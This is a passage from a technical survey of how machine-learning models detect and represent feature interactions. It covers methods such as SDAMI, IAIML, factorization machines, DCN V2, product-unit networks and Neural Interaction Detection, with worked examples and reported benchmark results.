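The 2013 experiments included a simple test of heredity. Choosing pairs from the features with the strongest main effects beat choosing random pairs on four of the five datasets, but never beat FAST. Strong main effects therefore helped locate interactions but were not sufficient on their own.

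### Interactions with weak main effects

Two recent methods aim to find interactions that heredity would miss. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) presents SDAMI, a method designed for data with many features and few examples. SDAMI first looks for features that have a main effect or an interaction "footprint", meaning that the interaction's average value changes with the feature. It then fits candidate main effects and pair terms for those features, with a penalty that removes weak terms, and finally trains small networks for the remaining terms.

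For independent features, a footprint is the same as a main effect in the functional ANOVA. SDAMI needs each feature in a pair to have some average effect of its own, though it does not require a separate main-effect term for each. The product x1x2 therefore leaves no footprint if both features are uniform between −1 and 1. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their screening cannot detect such cases, including XOR, but argue that exact cancellation is rare in real data. However, the screening may also miss a very small footprint when there are few examples.

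The SDAMI experiments do not test pure interactions either. The setting described as containing only interactions adds two functions of the form exp(sin(xi) + cos(xj) − 1), with inputs uniform between −2.5 and 2.5. Each is a function of xi multiplied by a function of xj, and main effects account for about 85% of its variance. With 150 examples and 150 features, SDAMI identified 60% of the true effects with almost no false positives.

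The reported error in this setting was 0.46 for SDAMI, 0.97 for a neural additive model and 5.85 for GAMI-Net. Always predicting the average outcome would give an error of about 0.9. The latter two models may have done badly because they were hard to train on so few examples. This is more likely than an explanation based on heredity, which cannot explain why GAMI-Net did so much worse than a constant prediction, or why the neural additive model missed main effects that it could represent.

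Krishnamoorthy's IAIML classifier comes closer to removing the need for main effects. It sorts each feature's values into four bins and computes the joint-information score described earlier for each pair of features. This score detects XOR and, if the bins match the squares, the 4×4 checkerboard that FAST ranks poorly. The score would miss an 8×8 checkerboard, because each cell of the 4×4 table would contain equal numbers of squares from each class.

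IAIML then uses the selected features in one of two ways. IAIML-R includes them in a search for patterns such as "high glucose and age over 60", and IAIML-A creates explicit terms for the pairs. A logistic regression combines a limited number of these patterns or terms with the original features.

Krishnamoorthy argues that FAST may overlook pairs with weak main effects because they leave little residual to explain. But if two features interact without main effects, the first stage removes nothing, and the whole interaction stays in the residuals. The results on synthetic data also suggest that EBMs handle such pairs well. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

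| Synthetic dataset | IAIML-A | EBM | XGBoost (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interacting pairs among 100 features | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.881 |
| Three products without main effects | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.961 |

IAIML-A scored slightly higher than the EBM on both datasets, but the EBM scored well above XGBoost on the first. Across all 40 datasets in the study, the EBM had a higher mean AUC than IAIML-A (0.919 versus 0.905).

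An experiment on IAIML itself gives better evidence against screening features one at a time. When Krishnamoorthy replaced its pair score with a score for individual features, mean AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.853. Sixteen of the 40 datasets were synthetic stress tests for interactions, so the loss on typical data may be smaller.

The form of the explicit terms also mattered. On a dataset based on modular arithmetic, IAIML-R reached an AUC of 0.997, but IAIML-A reached 0.710, because none of its products, sums or differences fitted the pattern.

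All six models in the study performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, on a problem based on parity in two groups of three features. The product x1x2x3, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, illustrates why. The mixed difference of x1 and x2 is 4 when x3 = 1 and −4 when x3 = −1. These values average to zero, so a method that scores pairs without accounting for x3 detects no interaction.

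### What a person can still read

A pair term is a surface, which one heat map can show in full. A three-way term needs one heat map for each value of the third feature. A four-way term needs 64 heat maps if each of the two extra features has eight values. At the EBM's default resolution of 64 bins per feature, a pair term has up to 4,096 cells, a three-way term about 262,000 and a four-way term almost 17 million.

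Higher-order terms are still explicit, because a user can read off exactly how much each one adds to a given prediction, but the user loses an overview of how the term behaves. EBMs, for example, accept three-way terms that a user specifies and report their contributions to individual predictions. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* shows that the software leaves these terms out of the graphs that summarise the whole model.

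The gain in accuracy from these terms is often small. In that guide's example, which predicts whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, the log-loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) was 0.2723 with main effects alone. Adding ten pairs reduced it to 0.2718, and adding ten triples reduced it to 0.2715. Enouen and Liu trained their models with different limits on the order and found larger differences in mean squared error:

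| Highest order allowed | Bike Sharing | California Housing | Wine Quality | Appliances Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.551 | 0.718 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.302 | 0.497 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.278 | 0.497 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.272 | 0.484 | 0.801 |

On the first three datasets, most of the improvement came from pairwise interactions. On the energy data, every kind of interaction made predictions worse, presumably because the extra terms fitted noise.

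In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the pair-term heat maps of EBMs and similar models often have contours so irregular that users cannot check them against what they know. Koike instead restricts each pair term to a single smooth peak or valley. In a model of survival on the Titanic, for example, one term peaks for women in first class.

This simplicity makes the model somewhat less accurate. On bike rental data, Koike's model with 15 terms had an error of 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for one with pairs, so it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from adding pairs. On Californian house prices, its error was 0.589, which was worse than the 0.550 of an EBM without pairs.

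The number of parts matters as well as their shape. Krishnamoorthy counts the parts a reviewer would have to inspect and finds an average of 3,273 table cells in an EBM, compared with 120 patterns, features and pair terms in IAIML-A. But a smooth heat map with thousands of cells may be easier to understand than 120 separate rules, and Krishnamoorthy notes that studies with human readers would improve the comparison. Krishnamoorthy, Koike, and Lou and colleagues did not test how well people read pairwise plots, so their claims about readability rest on their own judgement.

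### The cost of a provable explanation

Explicit terms might also help prove which features determine a particular prediction. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if holding their values fixed keeps the predicted class the same, however the other features vary within a stated range. The smallest such set is the most useful explanation.

In a model with only main effects, this set is easy to find. Suppose a model predicts the positive class when its score is at least zero, one input scores 5, and changing each of four features could lower that score by at most 1, 2, 3 and 6. The features with possible losses of 1 and 2 can vary together, because the score stays at 2 or more. Letting the next feature vary too could lower the score to −1. The smallest explanation therefore consists of the two features with possible losses of 3 and 6.

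Interactions break this calculation, because a feature that appears in several terms must have the same value in all of them. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) gives an example in which x2 appears in two pair terms. The terms contribute −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 = 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so changing x2 cannot reverse the prediction. But adding up the worst value of each term gives −4, which wrongly suggests that it could.

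Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation can be as hard for additive models with interactions as for neural networks in general, even if the order of the interactions is capped. Under standard assumptions, the number of checks required can grow exponentially in the worst case. For models with only main effects, it grows linearly. They prove that the problem becomes hard at some fixed order, but not that pairwise interactions are enough to make it hard.

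They also identify two ways to avoid the worst case. One is the cautious calculation, which lets each term take its own worst value. It never certifies an explanation that fails, but the explanation may include more features than necessary. The other is a model whose interactions divide the features into small separate groups. The method can then treat each group as a single term and find the smallest explanation exactly.

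The researchers tested both approaches on nine datasets, using models with pair terms. Their baselines were two greedy methods, which start with all the features and remove them one at a time. On the Adult income data, the cautious method's explanations used 26% of the features on average and took about a minute, while the better greedy method used 45% and took more than half an hour. However, the cautious method gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets.

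With separate groups, the exact method gave the smallest explanations on all nine datasets. On a dataset of German credit applications, its explanations used 31% of the features, compared with 55% for the better greedy method. On bike rental data, raising the maximum interaction order from two to four improved the model's accuracy score from 0.916 to 0.930. The method solved every case at orders two and three, but cases at order four, where the largest groups contained up to six features, were much harder to solve.

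## Networks that multiply features explicitly

A GA2M stores a separate table for each selected pair of features. This works well for features such as age or income, which a model can divide into a few dozen bins, but less well in recommender systems, where a single feature may identify a user or an advertiser and have a million possible values. Engineers of these systems instead built models in which multiplication is a basic operation. Recommender-system researchers call the interactions in these models "explicit", but the word usually means that the network contains a multiplication, not that a user can read off a term for each pair of features.

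### Crosses made by hand

The oldest method adds products of features to the inputs. Models usually represent a categorical feature as a set of columns, one for each value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. The product of the "Norway" column and the "evening" column is 1 only for people in Norway in the evening. If a linear model includes this product, called a cross feature, it learns one weight for that combination, and anyone can read that weight.

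A model with every possible cross has the form

f(x) = b + Σ wi xi + Σ wij xi xj,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of columns. The number of weights quickly becomes unmanageable. Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues (2026), in *tensorFM*, use an advertising dataset called Avazu, in which 22 features have 1.54 million values between them. That makes up to 1.2 trillion pairs of columns, but the training set has only 28 million examples, so most of the weights would have no data behind them. Engineers can make crosses share weights at random, or they can choose a few promising crosses themselves.

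### Factorization machines

In 2010, Steffen Rendle proposed the factorization machine, which calculates the weight of each cross instead of storing it. The model learns a short list of k numbers, called an embedding vector, for each column. The weight of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

wij = vi1 vj1 + vi2 vj2 + … + vik vjk.

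If the vector for Norway is (1, 2) and the vector for evening is (3, −1), the weight of their cross is 3 − 2 = 1. With eight numbers per vector, the Avazu data require about 12 million numbers instead of up to 1.2 trillion.

A reader can still compute each weight by multiplying the vectors, but the weights are no longer independent. With one number per vector, for example, the weights for the three crosses among three columns cannot all be negative, because their product is (v1v2v3)². Using two numbers per vector removes this restriction. A factorization machine also assigns weights to pairs that never occurred together in training, using what it learned about each value from other pairs. This is useful for prediction, but a reader cannot tell from a weight whether the pair occurred in the training data.

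Later versions multiply each dot product by a learned weight for the two features involved, such as country and hour. Mazzetto and colleagues' model, tensorFM, extends this to higher orders. For a value i of feature A, a value j of feature B and a value l of feature C, it adds

S_ABC × (vi1 vj1 vl1 + … + vik vjk vlk),

where S_ABC is a learned weight for that triple of features. The model builds the whole table of these weights from a few short vectors, which keeps it small and fast.

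On the Criteo dataset of real advertising data, most of the benefit came from interactions between pairs of features. AUC was 0.7939 without interactions, 0.8044 for a factorization machine and 0.8087 with learned weights for the pairs. The best tensorFM, which included higher-order terms, reached 0.8094.

A synthetic test shows how much the compact form restricts the interactions. Mazzetto and colleagues created three features with 20 values each and gave each of the 8,000 combinations a random label. On average, about 86% of the variance in labels assigned this way comes from the three-way interaction. A factorization machine reached an AUC of 0.661, and tensorFM with third-order terms reached 0.704. A lookup table with 8,000 cells would have scored close to 1, because the data contained a million examples and the label never varied within a combination. TensorFM had a term for the right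 three features, but its short vectors cannot represent an arbitrary table.

### Checking tensorFM's interaction strengths

Mazzetto and colleagues present tensorFM as interpretable because it yields a strength for every combination of features, defined as the combination's average absolute contribution across the training data. To check these strengths, they trained a model to predict reoffending from the 14 features in the COMPAS data, then compared the strengths with mutual information, which measures how much a combination of features reveals about the outcome.

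The correlation was only 0.40. The two lists shared more than 40% of their 36 strongest triples, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The strengths are therefore not arbitrary, but the comparison doesn't show how accurate they are, because mutual information is a poor standard for judging interactions.

One reason is that mutual information includes main effects. If the outcome simply copies one evenly split yes-or-no feature, every triple containing that feature carries one bit of information about the outcome, even though no features interact. Small samples also distort the estimate. The COMPAS features have about 15 values each on average, so a typical triple has about 3,000 combinations, nearly as many as the 4,098 training records. With so few records per combination, chance alone can make a triple look informative.

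The strengths have a similar weakness because tensorFM does not impose the zero-mean conditions of the functional ANOVA, so a third-order term can contain main effects and pairwise interactions. Purifying the terms first, or calculating mixed differences from the model's predictions, would give a better test of what tensorFM had learned.

### The cross layer of DCN V2

*Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced the cross network, which multiplies features in layers. Google researchers later developed a more flexible version, DCN V2. In *DCN^2*, Škrlj, Mramor and colleagues (2025) describe DCN V2 as a robust production baseline. Their own modified version makes more than half a billion predictions per second.

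A cross layer in DCN V2 computes

x(l+1) = x(0) ⊙ (W x(l) + b) + x(l),

where x(0) is the original list of inputs, x(l) is the output of the previous layer, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The layer takes weighted sums of what it receives, multiplies each sum by one of the original inputs and adds the result to what it received.

With two inputs and one layer, the outputs are

- x1(w11x1 + w12x2 + b1) + x1
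- x2(w21x1 + w22x2 + b2) + x2.

Suppose the prediction is v1 times the first output plus v2 times the second. The product x1x2 appears once in each, so its coefficient is

**v1w12 + v2w21.**

Every other term depends on x1 alone or x2 alone, so the mixed difference from 0 to 1 equals this coefficient. The whole interaction can be calculated from four numbers.

Looking only at the matrix W would still be misleading, because the interaction also depends on the output weights. If w12 = 3, w21 = −3 and both output weights are 1, the two parts of the interaction coefficient cancel and the features do not interact. If the second output weight is −1 instead, the coefficient is 6.

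### How embeddings and further layers prevent this reading

A second layer multiplies the products again. Let u11, u12 and so on be its weights, and set the biases to zero. The coefficient of x1x2 becomes v1(w12 + u12) + v2(w21 + u21), but the two features now also interact through x1²x2 and x1x2². The coefficient of x1²x2, for example, is

v1(u11w12 + u12w21) + v2u21w11.

The size of the interaction now depends on the values of x1 and x2, so no single number describes it. The number of terms also grows quickly. With 26 inputs and three layers, a cross network can produce 27,404 different products of up to four factors, including products that repeat a factor. Only 2,106 weights and biases control all their coefficients, so each weight affects many terms.

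Recommender systems often use fewer layers than this. *LiRank* (2024), which describes ranking models at LinkedIn, reports that two layers were enough and that adding more brought diminishing gains. Embeddings are therefore often a bigger obstacle than depth to interpreting the interactions.

If the network represents country and hour with 16 numbers each, a single cross layer produces 256 products between the two features. Each product has a coefficient of the form v1w12 + v2w21. The individual coefficients have no useful meaning, because doubling every number in the country embeddings and adjusting the weights to compensate would change them without changing any prediction. An analyst who wants the interaction between Norway and evening has to multiply all 256 coefficients by the corresponding entries of the two embeddings and add up the results. Repeating this for every country and hour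 gives a table like those in a GA2M, which may still need purifying.

Such a table is complete only if the cross layer is the whole model. DCN V2 normally includes an ordinary deep network too, and TensorFlow's *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)*, a tutorial on the method, attributes explicit interactions to the cross network and implicit ones to the deep network. But the deep network can also learn an interaction between country and hour. If the two networks run side by side and the model adds their outputs, the deep network can strengthen or cancel the interaction shown in the table. If the deep network instead processes the output of the cross layers, their contribution to the prediction can't be read separately.

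### Do ordinary networks learn products inefficiently?

The main argument for these designs concerns prediction, not readability. An ordinary network never multiplies one feature by another, so it has to approximate products. One way to do this uses the identity

x1x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) / 4.

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so hidden units can approximate it by forming x + y and x − y and approximating each square with straight line segments. The same method requires the cubes of four sums for a three-way product and the fourth powers of eight sums for a four-way product. A deep network can instead multiply two factors at a time, but it has to approximate each multiplication.

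Researchers have presented several kinds of evidence that this is a problem in practice. The 2017 cross-network paper reports that its model had lower log-loss than an ordinary network, with nearly ten times fewer parameters. In 2018, Beutel and colleagues measured how large a network had to be to learn products of embeddings with only one or two numbers each. They measured error on the training data, so their experiment tested a network's capacity to fit products more than its ability to generalise.

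Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed test in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*. They generated embeddings for users and items, made each rating the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding plus noise, and trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers to predict the ratings. They chose the noise so that a perfect model would have a typical error of 0.85 and a constant prediction would have an error of 1.13, as in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings.

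With 128 numbers per embedding, 128,000 users and about 11.5 million training ratings, the networks' error was still more than 0.02 above that of the true dot product. On the Netflix data, competitors had taken about a year to reduce the error by 0.01. Rendle and colleagues also found that longer embeddings and greater accuracy required more data.

However, an excess error of 0.02 corresponds to only about 6% of the variance of the dot product. A network with that error would have learned most of a sum of 128 products, but the part it missed would still matter commercially. Rendle and colleagues accept that a sufficiently wide network with enough data can approximate the function. Their evidence shows only that learning it takes a lot of data and a wide network.

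Rendle and colleagues also compared methods on real data, where each system ranked one item a user had chosen against 100 random ones. A carefully tuned dot-product model placed the chosen item in the top ten 72.9% of the time on film data and 89.0% on Pinterest data, compared with 70.9% and 87.8% for a model that combined a dot product with an ordinary network. They acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the combined model, so this is weaker evidence about multiplication than the synthetic test.

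The TensorFlow tutorial goes further and states that ordinary networks "cannot efficiently approximate even 2nd or 3rd-order feature crosses". Li and colleagues provide a counterexample for second-order crosses of numerical features. They trained ordinary networks on 7,000 noisy examples generated from x1x2 + x3x4, with 20 irrelevant features added. The networks ranked both true pairs first. Their typical error was 0.044, and the noise alone accounts for 0.024, so they explained more than 99% of the variance of the two products. The difficulty therefore depends on how many products the network must learn and how many factors each has.

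### Ratios

Multiplying features helps only when the function being learned contains products. Recommender systems often use ratios, such as clicks on an item divided by the number of times people saw it. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (Trapeznikov, Gulevskaia and colleagues, 2026) points out that cross layers cannot form ratios directly, because they produce only non-negative whole-number powers of their inputs.

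In a synthetic test, models had to learn the quotient of two features from data that also contained six irrelevant ones. An ordinary network's squared error was 9 to 111 times lower than DCN V2's in three of four input ranges, but about 7 times higher with small denominators. The ordinary network also ranked items more accurately than DCN V2 on three of four public recommendation datasets, although both models received hand-made ratio features there.

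Trapeznikov and colleagues give the cross layer a second branch that multiplies weighted sums by 1/x(0) instead of x(0). A single layer can then form any product of two inputs and any ratio with an approved denominator. In the quotient test, the new layer had the lowest error of all the models in three of the four ranges.

The researchers then tested the new layer on a short-video service whose ranking model relied on many hand-made ratios. Without those ratios, DCN V2 ordered 51.5% of video pairs correctly by viewing time, down from 55.9% with them. The new layer ordered 56.3% correctly without the ratios. In a two-week trial with users, the version with the new layer used 40% fewer input features and increased total viewing time by 0.33%.

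A layer that suits the function can therefore replace hand-made crosses, but engineers must still use their own knowledge to specify which features can be denominators. The layer's ratios are also no easier to interpret than a hand-made click rate, which is a named input, because the layer passes them to an attention network that mixes them with its other inputs.

### Product units

Product units offer a more general form of multiplication. Richard Durbin and David Rumelhart introduced them in 1989. A product unit raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results:

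y = x1^w1 × x2^w2 × … = exp(w1 log x1 + w2 log x2 + …).

A unit that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results can compute x1x2 with powers of 1 and 1, or x1/x2 with powers of 1 and −1. An input with a power of 0 has no effect on the product. If the unit receives the original features, its powers show which features it combines.

Negative inputs cause a problem, because a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value. Li and colleagues' real-valued network avoids this by replacing negative inputs to a product unit with zero and then adding 1 to all of them. Their complex-valued network uses numbers with both a size and an angle, so its product units can also produce waves. In both networks, each block computes

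h_out = h + B(product units(A(h))),

where h is a list of hidden features and A and B take weighted sums. Adding h back makes training more stable, and each network has two such blocks.

The product units in these networks multiply hidden features, each of which can mix all the original ones. The product of the hidden features x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, for example, is x1² − x2², which contains no interaction between x1 and x2, but squaring the single hidden feature x1 + x2 does create one. The powers are therefore not enough to identify which original features interact, so Li and colleagues measured interactions from the predictions of all their networks, using the average size of the mixed difference.

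### How well product-unit networks recovered interactions

Li and colleagues compared five networks on two synthetic tasks. The first, known as the Friedman benchmark, uses the function

10 sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5,

together with five irrelevant features. Only x1 and x2 interact. For the second task, the function was x1x2x3 + x4x5x6x7, with 20 irrelevant features and a little noise. It contains nine interacting pairs, three in the first product and six in the second.

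| Network | Friedman: typical error | Friedman: share of interaction strength on the true pair | Higher-order task: typical error | Higher-order task: true pairs in the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.170 | 31.0% | 0.135 | 3 |
| Ordinary with shortcut connections | 0.174 | 31.4% | 0.134 | 3 |
| Real-valued product units | 0.159 | 31.5% | 0.132 | 3 |
| Complex-valued, no product units | 0.186 | 27.4% | 0.138 | 3 |
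| Complex-valued product units | 0.078 | 60.7% | 0.080 | 9 |

On the Friedman data, the true pair ranked first in every network for all 25 combinations of five training runs and five input samples. Its strength was also nearly the same in every network, between 0.363 and 0.370. The true pair's share was higher in the complex product-unit network because the other 44 pairs had less strength there.

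Those other interactions were individually small. The average false pair was about 5% as strong as the true pair in the ordinary network and 1.5% as strong in the complex product-unit network. They may be a form of prediction error, since any error that is not additive produces some mixed differences. Consistent with this, the most accurate network had the highest share and the least accurate had the lowest. The true pair had the strongest interaction in all five networks.

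The differences were larger on the higher-order task, where the complex product-unit network recovered all nine pairs in each of 15 runs, while the others found a third of the pairs. Network size does not explain this gap, since the complex network without product units had almost the same number of parameters.

Judging by the size of their errors, the other networks had probably not learned the four-way product. Li and colleagues did not measure separately how well the networks learned each product, but the rankings support this inference. If the three pairs that each network found took the first three places, the other six pairs had an average rank of about 139 out of 351 in the ordinary network and 181 in the complex network without product units, compared with about 178 for a random order. The four networks therefore provide little evidence of interactions that a network had learned but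 nobody could read.

Finding all nine pairs did not require an accurate model either. The complex product-unit network's error of 0.080 is large enough that it could have missed half the variance of the four-way product. It still ranked the pairs perfectly because the true pairs only had to come out stronger than the irrelevant ones. The ranking didn't show that the pairs came from one three-way and one four-way product, and Li and colleagues leave recovering complete higher-order sets to future work.

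The advantage came from combining complex numbers with product units. The real-valued product-unit network was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and recovered no more pairs, and complex numbers without product units did not help. Complex product units can produce waves, which may suit the sine in the Friedman function, but the higher-order task contains no sine.

### When added products make predictions worse

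Explicit products sometimes reduced accuracy on real data. Li and colleagues trained networks on hourly bike rentals from the first 60% of the period and tested them on the last 20%. The inputs were four weather measurements and 22 columns of context, such as the hour, season and day of the week. One version of the ordinary network also received the 88 products of each weather measurement with each context column.

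| Model | Typical error (rentals per hour) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.8 |
| Ordinary network with 88 added products | 115.7 |
| DCN V2 | 109.8 |
| Real-valued product units | 92.3 |
| Complex-valued, no product units | 98.3 |
| Complex-valued product units | 82.4 |

The added products gave the network no new information, because each was a function of inputs it already had. They also added many weights that could fit accidental patterns, which may explain the higher error on later data. Products of two context columns, such as hour and working day, were not included, though they would help to describe commuting peaks. DCN V2 can form those products, but it did worse than the ordinary network on average, and its error varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 25).

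The complex product-unit network was the most accurate here, but not on every dataset. It had the lowest average error on four of six other benchmarks, including Friedman, while networks without product units did best on concrete strength and yacht resistance. When Li and colleagues predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, the complex network had an error of 4.18 with product units and 4.16 without them, compared with 4.52 for the ordinary network. Multiplying features therefore did not improve accuracy on that task, and any gain came from the complex numbers.

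## Reading interactions from a trained network's weights

In ordinary networks, interactions arise where features combine at hidden units. In 2018, Tsang and colleagues proposed Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which ranks interactions by how strongly the features combine at these units. After training, the method uses only the network's weights, not data or predictions. It therefore directly tests the claim that nobody can read the interactions from the network.

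### How Neural Interaction Detection works

Since almost every feature has some weight at every unit of a trained network, NID measures how strongly features share a unit:

1. Train a network with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero.
2. Measure the influence of each unit in the first hidden layer. To do this, multiply the absolute weights along every path from the unit to the output, and add up the products.
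3. For each pair of features, take the smaller of their two absolute weights at the unit and multiply it by the unit's influence.
4. Add up the results over all units in the first hidden layer.

In symbols,

strength(i, j) = Σ zs × min(|Wsi|, |Wsj|),

where zs is the influence of unit s and Wsi is the weight of feature i at that unit.

Suppose unit A has weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.1 for features 1, 2 and 3, and an influence of 1. Unit B has weights of 0, 0.5 and 3, and an influence of 2.

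| Pair of features | Unit A | Unit B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 × 1.5 | 2 × 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 × 0.1 | 2 × 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 × 0.1 | 2 × 0.5 | 1.1 |

Feature 3 has the largest weight in the network, but it adds little to the last pair because feature 2 has a weight of only 0.5 at the same unit.

Tsang and colleagues compared six ways of combining the weights, including the mean and the maximum. The minimum ranked more true interactions ahead of the first false one than any of the others did. Unlike the mean, it also gives a strength of zero whenever one of the weights is zero.

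For higher-order interactions, the method makes a greedy pass over the units. It sorts each unit's features by absolute weight and takes the top two, the top three and so on, up to the full set, as candidates. Unit A gives features 1 and 2 at strength 1.5, and all three features at strength 0.1. Unit B gives features 2 and 3 at strength 1, and all three at strength 0. With 30 features and 140 units, this produces at most 4,060 candidates, out of more than a billion possible sets. To decide how many to keep, Tsang and colleagues add the candidates one by one to an additive network until its accuracy stops improving.

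### What the method gets wrong

The formula ignores the biases and the range of the features, though both affect whether a ReLU unit produces an interaction. For example, if x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1, the sum inside max(x1 + x2 + 5, 0) never falls below 3, so the ReLU never changes it and the output is additive. If the unit has an influence of 1, NID still assigns the pair an interaction strength of 1. It would assign the same strength for max(x1 + x2, 0), which does contain an interaction, and for max(x1 + x2 − 5, 0), which is always zero.

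NID also doesn't use the signs of the weights, so when two units cancel, as in the earlier example of max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0), it still adds their strengths together. The same problem affects the influence of a unit. Suppose a first-layer unit feeds two second-layer units with weights of 0.5 and −2, and these have output weights of 3 and 1. Its influence is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5. But when both second-layer units are active, raising the first-layer unit by 1 changes the output by only 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Tsang and colleagues prove that the influence is an upper limit on the size of this effect, but it can be much too high.

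The method can also miss interactions, because it considers only the first hidden layer. In

max(max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0) − 1, 0),

each first-layer unit receives one feature, so NID gives the pair a strength of zero. But with inputs of 0 and 1, the output is 1 only when both features are 1. Tsang and colleagues accept this limit for the sake of speed and argue from their test results that the first layer is usually enough.

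A third kind of error comes from main effects, which an ordinary network computes in the same units as everything else. If a unit that mainly computes the main effect of x1 also has a sizeable weight for x2, the method credits the pair with an interaction.

Linked pairs cause trouble for the greedy pass. The function x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 has no three-way interaction, but it equals

((x1 + x2 + x3)² − x1² − x2² − x3²) / 2.

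A network can therefore approximate it with units that each add up all three features and together approximate the first square. Each of these units weights the three features equally, so the triple receives the same strength as the pair. At every unit, the method proposes the triple but only one of the three pairs, so the triple can rank highest. Tsang and colleagues report this confusion and leave open whether it comes from their method or from the network. The formula suggests that both are involved, because each unit does contain a three-way interaction, but these interactions cancel in the sum.

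### The 2018 test

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten synthetic functions of ten features each, with 30,000 examples per function. They measured AUC, the chance that NID assigns a truly interacting pair a higher strength than a non-interacting one. They also tried a network with an extra branch for each feature to absorb its main effect.

| Function | RuleFit | Additive Groves | NID | NID with main-effect branches |
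|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F4 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F6 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Additive Groves is the tree-based method of Sorokina and colleagues, and RuleFit measures interactions from averaged predictions. NID had the highest mean and ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves. But the comparison dates from 2018, and much of the gap came from the function F6. Without F6, the means would be 0.90 for Additive Groves, 0.92 for NID and 0.94 for NID with branches.

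The branches helped on F2 and F4, where an ordinary network had mixed main effects into its interactions. They hurt on F6, where they replaced most of a three-way interaction with the separate parabolas described earlier. This lowered NID's AUC, although the network contained little of that interaction for NID to find.

A high AUC can also hide many errors. In a test with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, NID reached an AUC of 0.984. Since there were almost 500,000 false pairs, about 8,000 false pairs ranked above each true pair on average. Anyone reading down the list would need to know whether a few badly ranked true pairs account for much of that average.

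On real data, the true interactions are unknown. In a network that separated the letters A–M from N–Z using 16 measurements of each letter's shape, every pair of measurements seemed to interact by NID's measure. Tsang and colleagues consider this plausible because the boundary between the two groups is arbitrary and must be complicated. But units that mix all the features for other reasons would produce the same result.

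### A topological variant

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a variant that tracks how features become connected instead of multiplying weights. The method, Persistence Interaction Detection, divides all absolute weights by the largest one, then lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and adds each connection to the network when the threshold reaches its weight. A set of features is "born" at a unit when it first connects to the output through that unit with no other feature attached, and it "dies" when another feature joins. The difference between the thresholds at birth and death measures the strength of the interaction.

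Suppose the influences of units A and B in the example above are their output weights. The largest weight is 3. Features 1 and 2 connect to the output through unit A at a threshold of 1/3, and feature 3 joins them at 0.1/3, so the gap is 0.3. Features 2 and 3 connect through unit B at 0.5/3, and feature 1 never joins, so the gap is about 0.17. The two pairs rank in the same order as under NID.

Liu and colleagues applied both methods to the same networks, trained on the ten functions from 2018. The mean AUC was nearly the same, at 0.957 for their method and 0.951 for NID. They suggest that the later layers mattered little in these networks, so following connections through all the layers could add little. Both methods were sensitive to the strength of the penalty on the weights. The type of penalty seems to matter less, since the mean AUC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 when Tsang and colleagues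 compared six types.

The main theoretical advantage of the topological method is that its interaction strengths are provably stable. If no scaled weight changes by more than a small amount, the strength of any interaction found both before and after the change shifts by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. An extra round of training should therefore not overturn the ranking of interactions.

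The topological score is stable under small changes to the weights, but it can differ between networks that compute the same function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same. NID's strengths don't change either, because the two factors cancel, but the topological strengths do, because the method compares individual weights. Like NID, the topological method leaves out the biases, so it also reports an interaction for max(x1 + x2 + 5, 0).

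### Bilinear layers

These errors arise because the effect of an activation depends on the input. One remedy is to change the network so that its weights determine the interactions directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with bilinear layers, which have no activation function. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. The output is a weighted sum of these products:

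output = Σ pa (wa · x)(va · x) = xᵀQx,

where wa and va are the two lists of weights at unit a, and pa is the unit's output weight. The matrix Q has one entry for every pair of inputs, and the coefficient of xixj is twice the entry in row i and column j.

For example, a single unit might compute

(x1 + 3x2)(2x1 + x2) = 2x1² + 7x1x2 + 3x2².

The matrix has 2 and 3 on its diagonal and 3.5 in both off-diagonal entries. The mixed difference from 0 to 1 is exactly 7, regardless of the other features' values. If the second factor were 2x1 − 6x2, the x1x2 terms would cancel and the off-diagonal entries would be zero, even though every weight has a magnitude of at least 1. The matrix therefore reflects cancellations that NID does not account for.

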